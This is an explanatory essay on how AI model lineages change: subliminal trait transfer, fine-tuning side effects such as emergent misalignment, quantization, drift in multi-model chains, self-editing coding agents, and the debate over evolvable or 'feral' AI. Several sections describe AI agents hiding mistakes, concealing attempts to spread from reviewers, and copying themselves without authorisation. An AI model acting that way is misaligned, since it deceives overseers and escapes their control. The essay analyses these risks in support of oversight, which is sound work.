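Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when the teacher and student had started from the same pretrained base model. One proposed explanation for this is that the same weights affect many outputs, so making "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. Training a student with the same weights to produce those numbers would then make "cat" more likely too. In an unrelated model, the same numbers would be tied to other words.

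The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. A rank that was too high or too low weakened the effect, and training all the weights eliminated it. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. One Qwen student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

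"Artifact" fairly describes the effect in the open models tested, but it may not cover all cases. The original study found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service for those models works. Even if the effect is fragile, developers can't remove the trait by filtering the data for it, because the data consist only of numbers, and they may miss it in testing if they use the wrong system prompt.

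These experiments covered a single step from teacher to student, so they don't show whether a trait would build up or fade over a series of students. A developer who had archived the base model could undo the transfer by starting again from that model with data from a different teacher.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. The successor starts with all its predecessor's weights, so it inherits most of what the predecessor could do. But the weights the developer wants to change also affect other behaviour. In the experiments on subliminal learning, training on lists of numbers changed a model's favourite animal. Nief and colleagues also cite Betley and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misaligned well beyond that task. In their best-known case, a model that learned to write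 insecure code then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

A model can learn new skills without getting worse at old ones. Gilestro trained three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on six skills, such as answering science questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. Each generation started from its parent's trained weights and learned one new skill from 300 examples. It also trained on 150 examples of the skills its lineage had learned earlier, a technique called replay. By the end, accuracy on the first skill had risen from 85% to 88%. Average accuracy over all six was 79.6%, about the same as for a single model that learned them alone. Every lineage used some form of replay, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy would have fallen without it.

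Replay protects only the skills that somebody thinks to include. Suppose each round of fine-tuning reduces the quality of a neglected skill by 2%. After 20 rounds, each starting from the previous version, the skill keeps about 67% of its original quality. If the developer instead makes every version directly from the original base model, the skill stays at 98%. Each version then has to relearn all the earlier improvements, but a developer who has kept the training examples can include them in its fine-tuning.

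Gilestro also tried mixing old weights into new ones. Lineages that averaged their weights with those of their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached an accuracy of 66%, compared with 27% for lineages that averaged with another lineage in every generation. Lineages that never averaged their weights did better than both.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often compress a finished model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with a trillion parameters from two terabytes to about half a terabyte. The weights become approximate because each is stored as one of 16 possible bit patterns instead of one of 65,536.

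One common compression method divides the weights into blocks and rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.07 and the grid has seven steps on either side of zero, each 0.01 wide. A weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02. No weight moves by more than 0.005, but its exact original value can't be recovered from the compressed file.

Rounding again on the same grid changes nothing, because 0.02 is already a grid point. This holds even if the program recalculates the grid from the compressed weights, since the largest weight is still 0.07. Exact copies of the compressed file add no further error, and anyone with the original weights can go back to them or make a better compressed version.

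Rounding errors can add up if the grid of allowed values changes between steps. Rounding 0.47 to the nearest tenth gives 0.5, and rounding that to a whole number gives 1 under the usual rule, although rounding 0.47 directly to a whole number gives 0. Compressing the original directly to the smallest version avoids this.

Alternating compression with training is riskier, because each round of training moves the weights off the grid and the next compression rounds them again. If training raises a weight from 0.02 to 0.024, rounding returns it to 0.02. After ten such rounds the weight is still 0.02, whereas without rounding it would have reached 0.06. Rounding exaggerates a change that takes a weight just past the midpoint, turning 0.026 into 0.03. A developer can avoid both problems by keeping the weights at full precision for training and compressing only the versions released to users.

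### Text passed from model to model

In a chain of AI agents, information can change as it passes from one model to the next, even if the models themselves stay the same. Researchers study this with a version of the game of telephone, in which each model receives a text, rewrites it and hands it on.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, started with an invented news article about a plan to renovate three libraries. It contained 26 details, such as names, dates, percentages and quotations. At each of 100 steps, a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash had to share "the important parts" with the next. Across 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 details survived. Names and places lasted well, while evidence and expressions of doubt soon disappeared.

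Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and the number of details then stayed at around nine. If every step had removed the same proportion, about 21 of the 26 details would have been left after 20 steps. The instruction asked for the important parts, so the first few models cut the text and left little for later ones to remove.

Drift, by contrast, moves lineages in different directions, as the centres of the bell curves did, and they keep losing variety by chance until one variant is left. Rewriting by a language model pushes different texts towards a similar result, which researchers call an attractor. Ghafouri and Ferrara also started chains from texts that expressed very different degrees of certainty, and the chains converged on moderate confidence.

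Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tried to locate attractors for a text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts, then fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final value = intercept + slope × initial value

If the slope is between −1 and 1, feeding each result back into the formula leads to a fixed point at intercept/(1 − slope). For example, an intercept of 2 and a slope of 0.2 lead to 2.5 from any starting value. A slope near zero means a strong attractor, because the starting text hardly affects the result.

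Every combination of model, task and property had a fixed point by this test. The test is fairly easy to pass, because any process that partly scrambles a bounded quantity will tend to produce a slope below 1. The strength of attraction is more informative. It was weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to near zero. On average, GPT-3.5 shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

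The first rewrite doesn't always predict how a text will turn out after many. In one task, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. For two models, the fine-tuned versions ended up with shorter and harder-to-read texts than the base versions did. Perez and colleagues suggest that this may reflect what people prefer in a model's answers, so it may not be accidental.

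The stable end point can also be a pair of texts. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. After the first few rounds, each version closely resembled the one two steps earlier, so the text switched between two wordings. This similarity averaged 0.60 for Llama3-70B in English and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 means identical. The pattern persisted when the researchers varied the instructions or alternated between four models. Their method probably encouraged the pattern, because they generated ten paraphrases at each step and always passed on the most probable one.

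A chain of different models may lose facts even if the models share an attractor for wording. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that texts passed through chains of translations became more distorted as the chains grew longer, and that adding languages or models often made the distortion worse.

Nobody can recover the missing details from the last text in a chain. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to present the final version to a human reader, the average number of details rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. Readers didn't notice what was missing. They remembered fewer facts from the retold texts than from the originals, but rated the retold texts as more credible and polished. If the original article still exists, a simple remedy is for each agent to pass it along with its own summary, so that the next agent works from the article itself.

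## Deliberate change in AI lineages and the dispute over evolvable AI

Developers make most new versions of an AI system to improve on earlier ones. They train a model further, rewrite the program around it or merge it with another model, and keep the result if it performs better. This directed variation lets a lineage keep adapting even when every file copy is exact. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether it also keeps the lineage under human control.

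### How directed variation replaces mutation

Copying errors arise in proportion to the number of copies, so a population may wait tens of thousands of generations for a helpful one. A developer can make a hundred variants in a day from a single copy.

Directed changes can also be much larger than copying errors. Suppose a new feature needs 20 lines of code that are useless unless all of them are present. A programmer can write all 20 before testing anything. Copying errors would have to produce them together, and at an error rate of one bit in 10^15, even two particular bits would flip in the same copy only once in 10^30 copies.

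Large random changes rarely help, for a reason that the geneticist Ronald Fisher explained in 1930. He pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its n traits, at a distance d from the best possible point. A random step of length r brings it closer with a probability of about

1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. With 100 dimensions, a step a tenth as long as the distance to the best point helps about 31% of the time. With a billion dimensions, as in a model with a billion weights, a step of the same relative length practically never helps. Very small steps still help almost half the time, but they achieve very little.

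Training gets around this by calculating a direction. For each weight, the training program works out whether raising or lowering it would reduce the model's error on the current examples, and then it moves all the weights together. A random step in a billion dimensions typically has only about 1/√n of its length, or one part in 32,000, along any given direction. The calculated step therefore gets about 32,000 times as far in the right direction as a typical random step of the same length. (This is idealised, because Fisher assumed a single smooth peak and the examples show the right direction only roughly.)

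A language model's edits to a program fall between random mutations and calculated steps. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a 2023 method, Evolution through Large Models, that uses a language model trained on code as an "intelligent mutation operator". The model rewrites part of a program, and a test determines whether the result is kept. Many of the edits fail, but because the model has learned from working programs, its edits are far more likely to run than random strings of characters.

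Exact copying helps this kind of adaptation because it preserves what earlier versions gained. Suppose each version adds one improvement, and each existing improvement has a probability q of disappearing before the next version. If k is the current number of improvements,

next k = (1 − q)k + 1

and k settles at 1/q. A lineage that loses 1% of its improvements at each step stalls at 100, because by then it loses one for every one it adds. With q = 0, it never stalls.

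In a population that relies on copying errors for improvements, more accurate copying reduces both the losses and the supply of improvements. The best number of copying errors is zero when improvements come from deliberate changes instead. Retraining can still lose earlier gains through side effects, but a developer with an exact copy of the old version can compare it with the new one and restore the old one if needed.

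### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models for others to download and modify. It used the recorded links between models to draw family trees. Some lines of descent were nearly 40 generations long. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members in five generations. The original model had 18 direct offspring, only two of which had offspring of their own.

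The researchers measured relatedness by comparing text, not the models' weights. Each model has a metadata record that lists details such as its licence, languages and task. They counted the words in each record, made rare words count for more, and scored how similar two records were, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. They also tried two other measures and repeated all three on the longer descriptions called model cards, and the general pattern was the same.

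Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as expected. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other, on average, more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent, because each would pick up its own changes.

A trait with two possible values shows what this result requires. If each child independently switches to the other value with probability m, it matches its parent with probability 1 − m, and two siblings match each other with probability (1 − m)² + m². Siblings are more likely to match each other than their parent only if m is above one half. At m = 0.8, a child matches its parent 20% of the time and its sibling 68% of the time. So siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if many families have traits that most of the children change in the same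 way.

Record-keeping may explain part of the effect. A fine-tuned model's tags name its parent, so siblings share a tag that the parent lacks. Fine-tuning software also writes stock phrases into model cards, and about 30% of derived models have a card that contains "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

Several traits changed mostly in one direction:

- About 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs had different licences. The changes ran mainly from commercial or restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive ones. A single ranking of the 20 commonest licences accounts for the direction of 84% of the changes.
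- Models that listed many languages had offspring that listed only a few, most often just English.
- A child's model card was about half as long as its parent's, on average.
- The task changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of those changes fit one order, which runs from extracting features of text or sound, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning.

Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", although genetic drift has no preferred direction. People chose a new licence or task, or software filled in a default, so none of the changes looks like a copying error. The language trend is harder to interpret, because a model whose developer lists only English may still handle French as well as its parent did. The study is good evidence that people's choices and habits steer these lineages, but it doesn't show how the models' abilities changed.

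### A program that edits its own code

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system began with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software, and produced 80 new ones like this:

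1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favoured agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive had some chance.
2. The parent examined logs of its own test results and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent added that feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The system tested the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it did well.
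5. If the new agent ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discarded it.

The language model's weights stayed fixed. The lineage consisted of the code around the model, such as its editing tools and its procedure for checking its work. One useful change let the agent replace a piece of text in a file, where the original agent had to rewrite the whole file. Another made it attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best answer.

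Scores rose on both sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot:

| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| The same, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| The same, with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
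| SWE-bench Verified, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The archive improved the results. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their own parents. When a comparison run kept only the latest working agent, one bad change held back every later agent, and the results were worse. Results were also worse when the original agent made all the changes, with early gains that soon tapered off. In the full system, agents that had become better at programming made the later changes.

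Selecting the agent with the highest score also selects for luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during evolution but 30.7% on the full set. With 50 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score by six or seven points, so the top score among dozens of agents is likely to be partly luck. The original agent, which was not selected for its score, got 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full set.

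SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, now rates the benchmark "Flawed". The 50% score is therefore no longer a good measure of how well the agent programs. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is less affected than rankings of different models, because the original and evolved agents used the same language model and would both have benefited from remembered answers. The gains also carried over to Polyglot.

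*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that extend the idea. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the performance of whole branches of the family tree to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools while it works. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own rules for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions newer systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

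AI companies also use models to build their successors. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the second. Neither figure measures how much of the direction comes from the models, since a person can decide what to build and leave all the code to Claude.

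### Whether selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will shape AI systems in ways their developers don't intend. He calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends to. For example, a company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will tend to earn more, so other companies will copy it.

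Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three. They vary because users adapt them to different purposes. Later systems resemble earlier ones if developers copy, imitate or retrain them, or just reuse their training data. His argument doesn't depend on copying errors, or even on copying, because resemblance is enough.

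He supports this with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of any trait z changes from one generation to the next:

W·Δ(average z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w·δ)

Here w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, W is the average of w, and δ is the difference between an individual's trait, z, and the average among its offspring. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term, the average of w times δ, covers all change between parent and offspring. It is zero if copying is exact, but deliberate modification can make it large, whether positive or negative.

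The equation therefore can't show by itself that selfishness will spread. Suppose customers copy agents that hide their mistakes 10% more often than honest ones, because the dishonest agents look more reliable. In each generation, developers find and correct a share c of the dishonest agents. When dishonest agents are rare, they spread only if

1.1 × (1 − c) > 1

so correcting more than about 9% of them per generation is enough to stop them. At 5%, they would settle at 45% of the population. The condition has the same form as Eigen's σQ > 1, with correction in place of copying errors. If nobody corrects the dishonest agents, exact copying lets them take over completely.

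Two parts of Hendrycks's argument seem overstated. He defines selfishness so broadly that an AI system that automates somebody's job will often count as selfish, even if it does exactly what its owner asked. That makes it easier to show that selfish systems will spread, but much of what spreads may be harmless or merely unwelcome. He also suggests that AI could evolve quickly because millions or billions of generations might pass in a human lifetime. But exact copying produces no new traits, however many generations pass, so the speed of evolution depends on how often somebody or something changes the systems and tests the results.

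### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal *PNAS*. Its abstract, reprinted by the Living Library, distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The three researchers warn that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, the world of self-copying programs in which parasites evolved.

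The variation they have in mind is mostly directed. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several sources of variation described in the paper. A system can write what it has learned into a form its successors inherit. Developers can pass on adapters (small sets of extra weights) or merge whole models. A language model could also work out what it needs in order to spread and find code for it online, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other species. All of these are compatible with exact copying, which would preserve the new code or weights.

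Breeding may not control AI as reliably as it has controlled farm animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at getting past a fence, whereas selecting AI for intelligence may make it better at deceiving people. It also warns that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for traits that evade that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

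That warning is right about selection, but it applies only if something produces escape traits. Suppose a review blocks 99% of agents that openly try to spread without permission, but only half of those that conceal the attempt. The agents that conceal it get through 50 times as often. But if no agent conceals anything and all copies are exact, even a billion rounds of review won't produce one that does. Bacteria can become resistant through copying errors, whereas in AI, concealment would have to come from training, deliberate changes or an agent's changes to itself. These are common enough to worry about, but people can restrict them in ways they can't restrict mutation in bacteria.

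Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes another route, in which people and their AI devices evolve together. If children's devices received their algorithms from their parents' devices, families would pass on both genes and software. Some combinations of the two might then leave more descendants than others. This scenario requires only "simple copying", because people and devices already differ. Frequent updates would disrupt this inheritance. If a company replaced everyone's software each year, a child's device would resemble classmates' devices as much as the parents' devices.

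Szathmáry helped develop the idea of major evolutionary transitions, such as the one from single cells to multicellular life, and the *PNAS* paper suggests that evolvable AI could be another. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) calls this premature. AI systems are becoming more complex and are beginning to work in teams, but similar changes occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

### Domesticated or feral

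The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July 2026 with *Domesticated, not feral*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is.

Boudry and Simon Friederich set out the underlying argument in a 2025 paper, whose abstract appears in Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. People select AI systems for traits they want, which could include obedience and a lack of aggression, so even fierce competition between companies need not favour selfish systems. The danger would come if AI "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

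This argument doesn't depend on copying errors either. If anything, it depends on their absence, because exact copies of a docile system stay docile, whereas dog breeders have to keep selecting against unwanted mutations. An escaped system that only made exact copies of itself would also stay the same. To evolve in the wild, it would have to change its own code, train itself further or pass on what it had learned.

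But change can be highly directed without being under human control, as it would be if an AI system designed its own successors without supervision. Friederich and Boudry's case for domestication holds only as long as people, or systems that people control, direct the change.

The Hugging Face data fit neither scenario neatly. People decided which models to modify and publish, as breeders do, but nobody directed the whole population. Some original developers attached licences meant to bind everyone who modified their models, but many descendants carry different licences. This supports the argument in the *PNAS* paper that control weakens when many people can modify a model independently. It is not evidence of selfish AI, because the models had no part in choosing their licences.

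Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even if people stay in charge, because breeders have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. The arithmetic supports them. If a model fails badly once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but ten million uses will produce about ten failures. Exact copying gives every copy the same hidden flaw, but it also means that once somebody finds the flaw, they know every copy has it and can replace them all with the same corrected version.

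Müller and colleagues also cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions or authorisation. They don't attribute this copying to evolution, but they see it as a possible route to the ecosystem scenario.

Their appeal to the precautionary principle is weaker. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible harm. They conclude that the only acceptable policy is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The declaration doesn't require that, because somebody still has to show that a particular measure is worth its cost. Boudry's doubts about timing are relevant to that cost, even if he is wrong about how much time there is.

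### Turning the dispute into measurements

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say regulators can't use it until they can tell when a system is moving from one to the other. They propose that an assessment should cover at least five properties:

1. whether the system can start new copies of itself
2. whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or added weights persist in later versions
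3. whether it can vary, for example by rewriting its code, by fine-tuning or by merging
4. whether rewards, test scores, markets or the need to avoid shutdown favour some variants over others
5. whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or other outside resources.

The third property covers deliberate changes and does not require copying errors. An assessment of copying accuracy alone would miss nearly everything on the list.

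Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of those they suggest are yes-or-no rules, such as that no agent should acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. A number from the theory of replicators, R, could supplement these rules. R is the average number of further copies that an unauthorised copy makes before somebody shuts it down. If R is below 1, one unauthorised copy leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies in total, including itself, which is two copies at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the number of copies can keep growing until they run out of computers. Regulators would want R to be well below 1, because a modified version might spread faster than the one they measured.

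They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, added weights and merges. Voluntary records would probably be incomplete. Laufer and colleagues could trace only the relationships that people had logged, and found that documentation shrank from parent to child models.

Another of their proposals, that every agent variant should carry a signature that its issuer can revoke, relies on exact copying. All exact copies of an approved agent have the same checksum, so one signature covers them all and one revocation can withdraw them. A list of banned checksums would be much weaker, because changing a single harmless byte gives a file a new checksum. A computer that checks signatures will refuse to run the altered file, because it no longer matches any approved version.
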